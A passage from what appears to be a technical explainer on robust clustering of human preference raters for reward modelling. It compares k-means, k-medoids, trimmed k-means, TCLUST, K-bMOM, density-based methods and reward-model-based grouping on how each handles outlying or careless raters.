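At x = 30, k-means isolates x and k-medoids keeps the real groups. At x = 60, both methods isolate x. Without x, the two real groups have a total of 4 under either method. Adding x to the upper group raises the k-means total by ¾(x − 12)² and the k-medoids total by x − 12. Isolating x instead merges the real groups, which brings the total to 154 for k-means and 30 for k-medoids. K-means therefore isolates x when 4 + ¾(x − 12)² exceeds 154, which happens above about x = 26.1, and k-medoids does so when 4 + (x − 12) exceeds 30, which happens above x = 38.

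K-means squares distances, which gives distant points more influence, so it fails earlier than k-medoids as x moves away from the groups. K-medoids eventually fails too, because merging the groups adds a fixed amount to the total distance, while keeping x in one of them adds an amount that grows without limit.

K-means also performs poorly before the switch. At x = 26, the centroid of the upper group is 15.5, which is higher than the weights of all three ordinary members. The medoid is still either 12 or 13, which are tied.

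The difference would be larger in a real pool than it is with seven raters. If ten raters held each of the six ordinary weights, merging the groups would add ten times as much to the objective under either method. K-medoids would then keep the groups separate with an outlier up to ten times as far from 12, but k-means only with one about three times as far, because it squares the distance.

| Raters at each ordinary weight | Raters at x | K-means switches at | K-medoids switches at |
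|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26.1 | 38 |
| 10 | 1 | 51.4 | 272 |
| 10 | 5 | 30.7 | 64 |

In the last row, five raters share the same extreme weight. They make up less than 8% of the pool of 65, yet they cancel most of the protection the medoids gave against one outlier. K-medoids therefore handles an isolated bad fit much better than a coordinated group.

Some troublesome raters lie between the groups rather than far outside them. García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, in *Robustness and Outliers*, call such points "bridge points" and note that checks on single features miss them, because they aren't extreme on any feature. Careless raters can end up there, because random choices shrink a rater's mean feature differences towards zero. If a group is centred on a mean difference of 12, a member who tosses a coin on half the pairs would lie near 6. That is closer to a group centred on 2 than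 to their own, so clustering around either means or medoids would put them in the wrong group.

### The breakdown point of one centre and of a clustering

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad points that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) illustrates it with five length measurements: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If someone records the fourth as 63.1, the mean jumps from 6.29 to 17.65, but the median stays at 6.28. One bad value among n can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, while the median's is about one half.

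A median can tolerate almost 50% bad raters when there is only one centre and the analyst already knows which points belong to it. Vouros and colleagues argue that k-medians has the same tolerance, but a clustering method can place an outlier in a cluster of its own, where there are no other points to offset it.

García-Escudero and Gordaliza (1999), in *Robustness Properties of k Means and Trimmed k Means*, studied this problem for a family of methods that differ in how they penalise distance. They expected methods to be fragile when the penalty rises faster the further away a point is, as it does for squared distance. More surprisingly, methods were still fragile when the penalty rose at a bounded rate, as it does for plain distance, even though such penalties protect a single centre.

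In the later chapter, García-Escudero and colleagues conclude that for k of 2 or more, k-means and PAM both have a breakdown point of zero on every dataset. A single rater placed far enough away can ruin either clustering, however large the pool is. They add that PAM resists a moderate outlier more often than k-means does, but fails if there are slightly more outliers or if one is very remote. The seven-rater example follows this pattern.

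The result assumes that a rater can be arbitrarily far away. On votes, no Hamming distance exceeds 1, so one rater can't force k-medoids to merge two groups if merging them would add more than 1 to the total distance.

No clustering method can have a good breakdown point on all data. If k − 1 clusters fit the data almost as well as k, a method can reasonably assign the spare cluster to a single added outlier. Researchers therefore compare methods on data with clearly separated groups. Even on such data, the breakdown point can't exceed the smallest group's share of the data when someone adds bad points, or half that share when someone replaces good ones. This is because a tight group of outliers as large as the smallest real group can draw a centre away from it. If the smallest group of honest raters makes up 4% of the pool, no method can guarantee that those raters will keep their own cluster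 when a coordinated group of the same size is added.

Hennig (2023), in *Some issues in robust clustering*, questions whether resistance to outliers is always desirable. A method that is unaffected by any distant group of up to 10% of the data will also miss a genuine cluster of that size. He knows of no formal definition that separates a group of outliers from a legitimate cluster, and argues that the user has to decide which is which, for instance by setting a minimum cluster size.

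### Choosing the starting points

Vouros and colleagues compared six ways to choose starting centroids, and several of them favour outliers. K-means++, a common default, picks the first rater at random, then picks each later one with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest start already chosen. In the example with x = 30, if the first pick is the rater at 2, the chance that the second is x is 784/1,088, or 72%. Maximin always picks the most distant rater, so it would choose x.

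ROBIN (short for "robust initialisation") avoids this by calculating a local outlier factor for each candidate, which compares the density around the point's nearest neighbours with the density around the point itself. It picks starting points that are far apart and have factors near 1, which is the ordinary value. With two neighbours per rater, x = 30 has a factor of 14.6, while the other six have factors between 0.67 and 1.25.

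Better starting centroids can hide the weakness of k-means, but they don't remove it. From starts at 2 and 12, Lloyd's algorithm keeps the real groups up to x = 44, well beyond the point where merging them gives a lower sum of squared distances. Above 44, the upper centroid is far enough out that the rater at 11 moves to the lower cluster. The raters at 12 and 13 soon follow, leaving x in a cluster by itself.

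Vouros and colleagues found that, across their synthetic and real datasets, deterministic starting methods did better on average than random ones, but simple random starts could find better clusterings over many runs. They also found that more sophisticated starting methods reduced the need for complex clustering algorithms. For rater data with possible outliers, comparing the groups from several starts makes more sense than keeping only the grouping with the lowest total within-group distance.

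### Choosing the number of clusters

Setting k = 3 would solve the problem in the example. Both methods would return the two real groups and x as a separate cluster, with an objective value of 4. Some statisticians recommend this approach, but García-Escudero and colleagues point out that outliers scattered in many directions would need a large number of tiny clusters, which are tedious to interpret.

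Analysts often choose k by the silhouette, a score for how well each rater fits their cluster. If a is the rater's average distance to the other members of the cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and by convention a rater alone in a cluster gets 0. To choose k, the analyst clusters the data for several values and keeps the one with the highest average score. According to *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering* (2025), averages near 1 indicate compact, well-separated clusters and averages near 0 indicate overlapping ones, but the raw values are difficult to interpret. In *Clustering with the Average Silhouette Width*, Batool and Hennig (2019) search directly for the clustering with the highest average, instead of using the silhouette only to compare finished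 clusterings.

For the rater at 11 in the three-cluster solution, a is 1.5 and b is 9, so s is 0.83. Averaging over all seven raters gives these results:

| Grouping | Average silhouette at x = 30 | At x = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Two real groups, x alone (k = 3) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Real groups merged, x alone (k = 2) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Two real groups, x in the upper one (k = 2) | 0.57 | 0.25 |

At x = 30, the silhouette correctly favours three clusters. At about x = 56 it switches to two, so at x = 60 it merges the real groups, although the six ordinary raters haven't changed. The difference between weights of 2 and 12 is negligible compared with their distance from x. This agrees with the general result, reported by García-Escudero and colleagues, that choosing k by average silhouette does not stop a limited number of added points from merging clusters, however far apart those clusters are.

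A wrong k can also make the groups unstable, even when no rater is extreme. Suppose four groups of three raters have average weights of 2, 12, 22 and 32, and k is 3. K-means has to merge two neighbouring groups, and each of the three possible mergers gives the same total squared distance between raters and their group means. One extra rater at 12, who may be ordinary and honest, makes that total larger for the two mergers that involve the group at 12, so k-means merges the top two groups.

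The silhouette is therefore a reasonable guide to k, but it is unreliable when the pool may contain extreme raters, so an analyst should also check cluster sizes. If the preferred solution puts nearly everyone in one cluster and one or two raters in another, it is worth removing the tiny cluster and choosing k again. Without x, the silhouette for two clusters is 0.87 and the real groups reappear.

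### Checking whether clusters are stable

Breakdown describes what happens to the centres, but analysts usually care more about who ends up in which group. *Dissolution point and isolation robustness* (Hennig, 2008) introduced the dissolution point, which reflects how many added points it takes to dissolve a single cluster. A cluster has dissolved if, after someone adds the points and runs the clustering again, no new cluster has a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with it, counting only the original raters. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them.

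In the example, adding x = 30 makes k-means merge {1, 2, 3} with {11, 12, 13}. Each original group makes up three of the merged cluster's six members, so its similarity is 0.5 and both groups dissolve. If a group of ten raters merges with a group of three instead, the larger group survives with a similarity of 10/13 (0.77), but the smaller one dissolves with a similarity of 3/13 (0.23). An outlier that forces a merger therefore does the most damage to the record of minority preferences.

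García-Escudero and colleagues summarise negative results for both k-means and PAM with a fixed k. Some methods that can add clusters, such as hierarchical clustering with a fixed distance limit, do better because they can isolate outliers without merging anything else. Stability also depends on the data. *When is Clustering Perturbation Robust?* (2016) shows that k-means is more stable under small changes when the data fall into clearer clusters.

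An analyst can test stability by bootstrapping, which means drawing raters at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original pool, clustering again, and comparing the clusters. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the manual page for Hennig's program, recommends 100 samples. It suggests that a valid, stable cluster should have an average Jaccard similarity of at least 0.75, and that a cluster averaging below 0.6 should not be trusted. Clusters averaging 0.85 or more count as highly stable. The bootstrap also works from only a table of distances, so it suits k-medoids on votes.

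But stable clusters can still be wrong, according to the manual. At x = 30, k-means merges the six ordinary raters every time the sample includes x. About 34% of samples leave x out, and in those the merged cluster splits, but the larger part still contains at least half of its raters. The merged cluster's average similarity is therefore at least 0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.83, which passes the 0.75 guideline. Clustering again without x is a quicker and clearer test, because it immediately separates the two groups.

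### Which method suits preference data

K-medoids is usually the better choice for grouping raters because it works directly with Hamming distances between votes and with the blended distances for raters who share few pairs. K-means needs coordinates that it can average. It works on complete votes coded as +1 and −1, because the squared Euclidean distance between two raters is then four times the number of their disagreements. But most rater pools have many blanks, and k-means needs some way to fill them.

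A medoid is also a real rater's record, so an analyst can read the labels that rater gave and see what the cluster has in common. A centroid may not match any rater, as in the merged cluster above, where it is a weight of 7, in the middle of the gap between two tastes. The medoid of that cluster, the rater at 3 or at 11, can also mislead because it represents only one of the two groups, so it helps to read a few other members' records as well.

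Using a real rater as the center of a group adds noise. Rousseeuw and Hubert note that the median is less efficient than the mean on normally distributed data. In large samples with one feature, it needs about 57% more raters to reach the same precision. The gap widens with more features, because a medoid keeps all the errors in one rater's estimates, whereas a centroid averages errors across raters. Suppose 50 raters share the same taste on 20 features, and each fitted weight has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The centroid will typically be about 0.6 from the true taste, while the medoid can be no closer than the nearest rater, who will typically be about 3 away. Means are therefore a good choice when each rater has few labels and the analyst has already limited how extreme the values can be.

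Means also suit large sets of comparisons described by embedding differences, where the number of pairwise distances rules out ordinary k-medoids.

In *GROS*, Cholaquidis, Joly and Moreno (2024) propose a compromise that changes only how k-means updates its centres. Their method splits a cluster's members into random groups (ten in their test) and averages each group. For each average, it finds the distance within which more than half of the averages lie, then chooses the average for which this distance is smallest. Averaging reduces the noise, and a few extreme members can spoil only a few of the groups. They compared the method with k-means, PAM and a trimming method on 1,000 simulated datasets with three clusters and many extreme values. They concluded that it was competitive, though they called this a toy example. Better centres alone would not solve the problem of the seven raters, because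 x can still become the only member of a cluster.

When it is practical to run both k-means and k-medoids, comparing their results is a useful check. If the groups are nearly the same, extreme raters probably have little influence, though both methods can fail together, as they do at x = 60. If the groups differ, the analyst can examine the most distant raters first. Both methods must put every rater in a cluster, including those who fit none.

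## Setting outliers aside while clustering

An analyst who uses k-means or k-medoids has to look for misfits afterwards. A simple way is to rank raters by their distance from the nearest centre. *ELKI* (2019), the catalogue of an open-source data-analysis library, includes this method without a clear reference, noting only that it seems to be common practice in some areas.

Ranking raters by distance from their centre after clustering fails on the seven raters, whose weights for answer length are 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13 and x. At x = 30, k-means with two clusters puts one centre on x and the other at 7. The distance of x from its centre is then 0, the lowest possible, while the honest raters at 1 and 13 are both 6 away and top the ranking. Rousseeuw and Hubert call these two effects masking (an outlier looks normal because it distorts the fit so much) and swamping (good points look like outliers).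 To avoid them, a program has to set outliers aside while it is computing the centres.

### Trimmed k-means step by step

Trimmed k-means, introduced in 1997, leaves out a fixed share α of the points and minimises the usual k-means total over the rest:

total = Σ_j Σ_(i in C_j, i kept) ‖x_i − m_j‖²

The program chooses which points to leave out as well as where to put the centroids m_j. Wu and Wu (2014), in *Modelling Data Dispersion Degree in Automatic Robust Estimation*, describe a modified version of Lloyd's algorithm for this. Applied to raters, it works as follows:

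1. Choose k starting centroids.
2. Find the nearest centroid to each rater.
3. Rank all raters by their distance from that centroid and leave out the share α with the largest distances.
4. Move each centroid to the average of the raters still in its cluster.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until nothing changes.

A rater left out in one round can return in the next, because step 2 measures everyone again.

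Suppose the program leaves out one of the seven raters and starts with centroids at 2 and 12. If x = 30, x is 18 from the nearest centroid and every other rater is within 1 of one, so the program leaves out x. The centroids stay where they are and the total is 4. The result is the same if x = 30,000. The method also works when x = 7, halfway between the groups, where a careless rater who chooses at random can end up.

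The lowest total is at most 4, because the program can always leave out x. It is below 4 when x lies between 0 and 4 or between 10 and 14, which is inside or right beside one of the groups. At x = 3.5, for example, the program still finds both groups, but it leaves out the honest rater at 1, and the total is 3.17.

When k is 2 or more, trimming protects better against outliers than replacing squared distances with plain ones, as k-medoids does. *A general trimming approach to robust Cluster Analysis* (García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2008) cites this result as a reason to build on trimming. The two ideas can be combined, since step 3 needs only a distance from each rater to a centre. With medoids in step 4, the seven raters again split into the two real groups, with a total of 4. The same procedure would work on Hamming distances between votes.

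### How much to trim

The lowest possible total at x = 30 depends on how many raters the program leaves out.

| Raters left out | Lowest total | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 154 | Nobody, and x has its own centre |
| 1 | 4 | x |
| 2 | 2.5 | x and one rater from the edge of a group |
| 3 | 1 | x and one edge rater from each group |

The total keeps falling as the program removes more raters, so the analyst can't choose how many to remove by picking the lowest total. The size of each drop is a better guide. Removing the first rater lowers the total by 150, while removing the second and third lowers it by only 1.5 each, which suggests that one rater is an outlier.

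Trimming protects the clusters only if the program leaves out at least as many raters as there are outliers. If an eighth rater has a weight of 60 and the program leaves out only one rater, the remaining outlier, whether 30 or 60, gets its own cluster. The real groups then merge and the total is 154, the same as with no trimming in the original example. Leaving out two raters brings the total back to 4.

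If the trimming share is too high, the program discards honest raters. At a share of 5%, a pool of 6,400 raters with no outliers would still lose 320. If a rater's point is an average over their labels, occasional contributors would be among the first removed, because random variation scatters points about five times as widely after 20 labels as after 500. Trimming can also remove a whole group with a minority preference if the group is smaller than the trimmed share.

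Real data may show no clear point at which to stop trimming. *Nonparametric framework for the definition, adaptive detection and probabilistic interpretation of outliers* (2026) applies trimmed k-means to records of the Old Faithful geyser, which form two obvious clusters and contain no major outliers. The fit improved almost linearly as the trimmed share grew, so the paper set the share at 1.8% to match the five anomalies that its own method had flagged. When the curve has no bend, the pool may have no distinct outliers and need little or no trimming.

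The trimmed share also depends on the number of clusters, because a small distant group can count either as a cluster or as outliers. García-Escudero, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Choice of trimming proportion and number of clusters in robust clustering*, illustrate this with 1,000 simulated points. Four compact groups contain 900 of them, and the other 100 lie in two scattered patches of 20 and 80. Their procedure accepted three answers:

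- six clusters with no trimming
- five clusters with somewhat less than 10% trimmed
- four clusters with 10% trimmed

To produce such a list, the procedure fits a model with k clusters and a given trimmed share, then simulates new datasets from the fitted model. It checks whether adding another cluster improves the fit to the real data more than it typically improves the fit to the simulated data. If it doesn't, k is a reasonable choice for that share. When the same k suits both a small share and a large one, the researchers would normally choose the smaller share because it keeps more points in clusters. The analyst still has to choose from the list, for instance by setting a minimum cluster size.

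Some methods replace the fixed share with a distance limit. For speaker recognition, where the number of outliers varies between recordings, Wu and Wu derived a limit from the distribution of distances that ordinary points would follow. *Robust Trimmed k-means* (Dorabiala, Kutz and Aravkin, 2021) reviews KMOR, which sets aside points that are more than γ times as far from their centroid as the kept points are on average, up to a maximum number. Among the seven raters, the six ordinary ones are on average 0.67 from their centroids, so with γ = 3 the limit is 2. KMOR would remove x at 30 but keep it at 13. A pool without outliers could then keep all its raters, but γ, like the fixed share, is hard to choose when the expected number of outliers is unknown.

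An analyst can also trim slightly too much and then check who was left out. If the program removes both x = 30 and the rater at 13, the upper centroid moves to 11.5. The rater at 13 is 1.5 from that centroid and x is 18.5 away, so the analyst can restore the rater at 13 and leave x out.

### Variants of trimming

**K-means--** follows almost the same steps as trimmed k-means, except that the analyst sets the number of outliers instead of their share. *Clustering with Outlier Removal* (2018) describes it as the only earlier algorithm for clustering and finding outliers together that is practical for large datasets. The paper also criticises it for assuming that clusters are spherical, an assumption trimmed k-means shares.

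**TCLUST**, which the 2008 paper introduced, allows clusters to differ in size, shape and spread. Trimmed k-means applies the same standard of distance to every cluster, so honest raters in a diverse group look more like outliers than those in a uniform one. TCLUST instead describes each cluster by a normal distribution and measures how well a rater fits cluster j by

fit = π_j φ(x; μ_j, Σ_j)

Here φ is the density of the normal distribution, μ_j is the cluster's centre, Σ_j describes its spread in each direction, and π_j is its share of the raters. The program assigns each rater to the cluster with the best fit, leaves out the fraction α of raters whose best fit is lowest, and re-estimates the clusters from the rest.

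Under this measure, a cluster could shrink onto a single rater, and the density there would grow without limit as the cluster's spread approached zero. TCLUST prevents this by capping the ratio between the largest and smallest cluster variances at c. With c = 1, all clusters are equally spread out and the method is close to trimmed k-means. A larger c allows some clusters to be tighter than others.

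García-Escudero and colleagues tested trimmed k-means and TCLUST on simulated data with 1,800 ordinary points in three groups and 200 outliers. They set the trimmed share to the correct 10% and averaged the results over 100 samples. With two features and equal, round groups, both methods misclassified about 1% of the points. When the groups had very different spreads and two of them overlapped heavily, trimmed k-means misclassified 12.9% and TCLUST 4.3%. Part of this error came from confusing outliers with ordinary points, even though the trimmed share was correct. In each sample, trimmed k-means kept about 46 of the 200 outliers and discarded as many ordinary points. For TCLUST, both numbers were about 22.

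TCLUST needs plenty of data because describing the spread of each cluster takes 210 numbers with 20 features. *Extending TCLUST to higher dimensions* (2026) notes that TCLUST with a single cluster and a large c is equivalent to an older robust method, the minimum covariance determinant. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend more than five points per feature for that method, which suggests that TCLUST would need over 100 raters per cluster to handle 20 features well. For a long time, users also had to choose the trimmed share by judgment. *Robust improper maximum likelihood* (2014) fixed it at 10% for one version in its comparison because TCLUST had no automatic way to choose it.

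**Robust trimmed k-means** makes the decisions gradually. Dorabiala and colleagues minimise

total = Σ_i v_i Σ_j w_ji ‖x_i − m_j‖²

The weight v_i measures how fully the program keeps rater i, and w_ji measures how strongly that rater belongs to cluster j. Both can take any value from 0 to 1 while the program is running. With seven raters and one outlier, the values of v_i must add up to 6. The analyst can let a rater belong to several clusters, for instance someone who shares one group's taste for detail and another's for politeness. Dorabiala and colleagues report that the method did better than two other methods on data with both outliers and overlapping clusters. They offer no principled way to choose the share of outliers or the number of clusters per point.

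### Why starting points matter

Trimming doesn't help if the program starts in the wrong place. Suppose x = 30 and the centroids start at 3 and 30. The distance from x to its nearest centroid is then 0, and the honest rater at 13 is the furthest away, at a distance of 10. The program leaves out that rater and moves the lower centroid to 5.8, the average of 1, 2, 3, 11 and 12. In the next round the rater at 13 is again the furthest away, so the program stops with a total of 110.8 and the upper centroid still on the outlier.

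Dorabiala and colleagues call trimmed k-means ineffective because it can't improve on a poor k-means result. This is fair if the program starts from the finished k-means clusters, which in this example leads to the same dead end. But the analyst can instead start from a pair of raters. Of the 21 possible pairs, the 15 that don't include x all lead to the correct groups. The correct groups have a total of 4, compared with 110.8 for the dead end, so an analyst who tries many random starts and keeps the lowest total will almost certainly find them. Extra starts help trimmed k-means here, but not ordinary k-means.

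K-means++ is a poor choice here, because it includes x in 67% of its starting pairs, compared with 29% for pairs chosen at random.

*K-bMOM* (Brunet-Saumard, Genetay and Saumard, 2020) proposes a way to choose starting centres that rarely include an outlier. The method draws many small samples, called blocks, and runs k-means++ in each one. It then adds up the squared distances within each block and uses the centres from the block with the median total. A distant outlier usually makes a block's total very large, so the median block is unlikely to contain one.

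They tested this on three groups of 300 points, with the coordinates of 27 points multiplied by 20, and repeated the test 300 times. They assigned each ordinary point to its nearest starting centre. On average, this put 34% of the ordinary points in the right group with k-means++, 75% with random starts, 95% with the block method and 74% with ROBIN, the density-based method described earlier.

ROBIN did worse when the outliers formed their own cluster. It averaged 97% with nine distant outliers but 38% with 27, while the block method still reached 94%. ROBIN measured density from each point's ten nearest neighbours, so a group of nine outliers looked sparse but a group of 27 probably looked like a real cluster. An initialization that resists isolated mistakes may therefore still fail when raters collude.

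### Clustering with blocks

In each round, K-bMOM (bootstrap median-of-means clustering) draws new blocks of points from the whole dataset, assigns the points in each block to the nearest current centre and recalculates the centres from that block alone. The next round starts from the centres of the block with the median total. Cholaquidis and colleagues also average small groups of points, but they take each group from within a single cluster.

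The method depends on more than half the blocks being free of outliers. If a share p of the points are outliers and each block has b points, this requires

(1 − p)^b > 1/2

With 2% outliers, 67% of 20-point blocks are clean. With 10% outliers, only 12% are clean, and a block can have at most six points. Each block must also have more points than there are clusters, so with five clusters the method can't guarantee protection above about 11% outliers. Small blocks also miss small groups. A preference held by 4% of raters would be absent from 44% of 20-point blocks.

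Brunet-Saumard and colleagues compared K-bMOM with other methods on 1,500 simulated points in five groups. They turned 30 points into outliers by multiplying their coordinates by 10 or −10, and repeated each test 50 times. They gave every method the correct number of clusters, and trimmed k-means the correct number of outliers as well. The table gives the average adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the clusters match the true groups perfectly and about 0 when the grouping is random. The other methods started from k-means++ centres, except in the last column, where they shared the starting centres from the block method.

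| Method | Equal groups | Unequal sizes | Unequal sizes and spreads | Equal groups, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.467 | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.825 |
| K-medoids | 0.456 | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.841 |
| Trimmed k-means | 0.601 | 0.656 | 0.597 | 0.820 |
| K-bMOM | 0.981 | 0.905 | 0.786 | 0.986 |

With k-means++ starts, trimmed k-means scored about 0.60 to 0.66, mostly because one of its centres ended up among the outliers, as in the seven-rater example. A robust start raised its score to 0.82. The paper's text gives "up to 0.82" for the improved methods, but its table shows 0.84 for k-medoids. Ordinary k-means gained more, from 0.467 to 0.825, so on this measure the starting centres mattered more than the trimming.

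K-bMOM did best in every test, but its developers ran the simulations themselves and gave trimmed k-means at most five rounds from the centres supplied. Trimmed k-means might have scored closer to K-bMOM with many random starts. The tests also used ordinary simulated points with distant outliers, so they give little evidence of how well either method would sort raters.

Another limitation of K-bMOM for this purpose is that it doesn't return a list of outliers. It ends by assigning every point to the nearest centre, so the analyst has to rank the distances separately. This ranking is more reliable than one based on k-means, provided the outliers haven't moved the centres.

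### Treating sparse points as noise

Density-based methods do not use cluster centres, which outliers can pull away from the rest of the data. DBSCAN, the best-known of these methods, takes a radius and a minimum number of points as parameters. A point is a core point if at least that many points, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, and any other point within the radius of a core point joins that core point's cluster. DBSCAN labels all remaining points as noise.

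With a radius of 1 and a minimum of three points, the raters at 2 and 12 are core points. Their neighbours join them to form the two real groups, and the rater at 30 is noise. The analyst doesn't have to choose the number of clusters or outliers. But a radius of 8 would merge the two groups, because the raters at 3 and 11 are 8 apart. Also, three raters at 30 would form a cluster instead of being treated as noise.

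A single radius also works badly when some groups are tighter than others. A radius small enough for a tight group may turn most of a looser group into noise, while a larger one may merge groups that should be separate. HDBSCAN addresses this by examining all radii and keeping the clusters that persist over a wide range of them. Its main setting is the smallest number of points that can count as a cluster. If this is ten, eight raters who share an unusual but honest preference can't form their own cluster and may all become noise.

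Both density-based methods can find careless raters from a table of Hamming distances but may miss them when the points are mean feature differences. With Hamming distances, enough shared pairs and a radius of 0.40, like-minded raters (about 0.32 apart) could form clusters, while most raters who answer at random (about 0.50 from everyone) would be labeled noise. With mean feature differences, the random raters gather near zero, where they may form a dense cluster or connect two real groups.

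### Choosing a method

For raters described by a few features, trimmed k-means with many random starts is a reasonable first choice because it is easy to explain and gives a definite list of raters to check. TCLUST is better if the groups clearly differ in spread and the pool is large enough. For votes, HDBSCAN or trimming around medoids fits better because both can use blended Hamming distances.

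In the table, n is the number of points and k the number of clusters.

| Method | Set in advance | Returned as outliers | Distances allowed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed k-means | k, trimmed share | The share furthest from a centre | Squared Euclidean | n × k distances and a sort per round, for each start | An outlier takes a centre after a bad start or too little trimming |
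| K-means-- | k, number of outliers | That number of the furthest points | Squared Euclidean | Same as trimmed k-means | Same as trimmed k-means |
| TCLUST | k, trimmed share, limit c on spread | The share with the lowest fit | Distances adjusted to each cluster's shape | Trimmed k-means plus a spread estimate per cluster | Unreliable shapes with too few raters per feature |
| Robust trimmed k-means | k, share of outliers, clusters per point | Points with the lowest weight v | Squared Euclidean | n × k distances and weight updates per round | Wrong share of outliers |
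| K-bMOM | k, number and size of blocks | None | Squared Euclidean | Blocks × block size × k distances per round | Small groups missing from most blocks |
| DBSCAN | Radius, minimum number of points | Points outside every dense region | Any | Up to all n² distances | No single radius suits every group |
| HDBSCAN | Minimum cluster size | Points outside every lasting cluster | Any | Up to all n² distances | Small honest groups become noise |

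## Grouping raters by the reward model that explains them

The methods so far cluster raters using points or distances computed beforehand, so any error in a rater's point carries over into the clusters. With only 25 labels per rater, those errors can be large. An alternative is to fit k reward models and assign each rater to the model that makes their labels most likely. This compares raters with models instead of with each other, so two raters can join the same group even if they never judged the same pair.

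### Alternating between raters and models

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, look for the k reward models that maximise

total = Σ_i max_j Σ_(l in L_i) log P_j(l)

Here L_i is the set of labels from rater i, and P_j(l) is the probability that reward model j gives to label l, for instance under the Bradley-Terry formula. The inner sum, called the log-likelihood, measures how well a model fits a rater's labels. It is never positive, and a value closer to zero means a better fit. The maximum picks the best-fitting of the k models for each rater.

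The search resembles k-means, with reward models in place of centroids:

1. Choose k starting models.
2. Assign each rater to the model that gives their labels the highest log-likelihood.
3. Retrain each model on the labels of its own raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no rater moves.

Suppose six raters each judge 50 pairs in which one answer is longer, and choose the longer one 45, 40, 35, 15, 10 and 5 times. Each model here is a single number, the probability that the longer answer wins. If the two models start at 0.7 and 0.5, raters who chose the longer answer more than 30 times fit the 0.7 model better, so the first three raters join it. Retraining then moves the models to 0.8 and 0.2, and no rater changes group again.

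Park and colleagues also give a practical version that trains language models by direct preference optimisation. It picks k raters at random and trains a starting model on each one's labels. In each round it reassigns k randomly chosen raters and takes a few training steps on their labels, and at the end it assigns every rater to a model. As with k-means, a bad start can lead to poor clusters. If 10% of raters are unreliable, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five starting models is trained on an unreliable rater's labels.

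Using more groups (a larger k) can fit different tastes more closely, but each model then learns from fewer labels. Park and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on how far the trained models fall short of the best ones for each rater.

They tested the approach on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained on 5,373 comparisons from each of the five raters with the most labels, and divided the raters into two groups. On held-out comparisons, the group models picked the preferred summary more often than a single pooled model did, and the difference was statistically significant for the larger of the two language models they used. But five raters with thousands of labels each are very different from thousands of raters with 25 labels each, and the test included no known bad raters.

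The clustering method also assumes the labels are honest. Park and colleagues address dishonest raters with a separate scheme that charges each rater for the effect of their reports on everyone else. It asks raters for probabilities instead of a choice between two answers.

### A shared encoder and a small leak

PREC (Kim et al., 2026) adapts this approach to users with few labels. It first uses the clips from all users to train an encoder, a network that turns each moment of robot motion into 128 numbers. The encoder learns to predict how the robot's state will change. Its training uses no preference labels, so bad labels can't distort it. PREC then freezes the encoder and trains only a small scoring network for each group.

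The other change concerns small groups. A model trained on one or two users can memorise their labels, which makes the next round of assignments unreliable. PREC therefore lets every user contribute a little to every model:

weight of user i in group j = 1 if i belongs to j, and 0.05 otherwise

Kim and colleagues call this a leak. They prove that if the assumed share of users in each group stays fixed, neither step can lower the method's objective. The objective therefore converges, but the resulting groups may still be wrong.

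With 30 users, the leak has a modest effect. The 24 users outside a group of six add the equivalent of 1.2 users to it, or 17% of its total weight. In a pool of 6,400 raters, however, the 6,300 outside a group of 100 would add the equivalent of 315 raters, or 76% of the total, so the small group's model would mostly reflect other people's preferences. An analyst with a large pool would need a much smaller leak, which would also limit the influence of bad raters on groups they don't belong to.

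### How well PREC recovered simulated groups

Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 simulated users in each of four simulated walking or running environments. Each user labeled 50 clips. A user's preferences consisted of three weights that added up to 1, for example on energy efficiency, stable posture and regular gait. The user marked a clip as good if its weighted score exceeded 0.5.

Because the researchers knew the true weights, they could calculate silhouettes from them. The table gives the averages over the four environments.

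| Method | Two groups | Three groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Score profiles, one model per user | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| K-means on liked and disliked clips | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| K-means on mean feature differences | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| K-means on fitted weights | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

With two groups, PREC was barely ahead of the best k-means versions, and it did slightly worse than them in the Walker2d environment. With five groups, its average silhouette was at least twice that of any other method. The gap probably widened because users in neighbouring groups have more similar tastes when there are more groups, so errors in their individual points matter more. The last two k-means versions also had an advantage because they used the three features that determined the users' tastes, which PREC did not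 have.

PREC's lead with five groups varied by environment. Its silhouette score was 0.65 in Ant but only 0.37 in Walker2d, where the best k-means versions reached 0.25.

In separate tests, Kim and colleagues altered 16% or 28% of the labels with errors such as flipped labels, random choices and skipped clips. They then trained robot controllers on the group models and measured how well the controllers suited the users. PREC largely kept its lead. But the researchers added the errors to every user's labels, and no user was hostile. The results suggest that PREC can cope with evenly spread mistakes, but it remains unclear whether it can isolate a few careless or coordinated raters.

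The effect of the leak also varied by environment. Removing it lowered average satisfaction among the worst-off 30% of users from 0.481 to 0.364 in Walker2d, but only from 0.574 to 0.565 in HalfCheetah.

In the Hopper environment, PREC did much better than either one pooled model or a separate model for each user when users gave 10 to 50 labels each. When they gave 500 each, the separate models did best on average. Joint grouping therefore seems most useful when raters give few labels, as most do in large preference datasets.

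### Results with human raters

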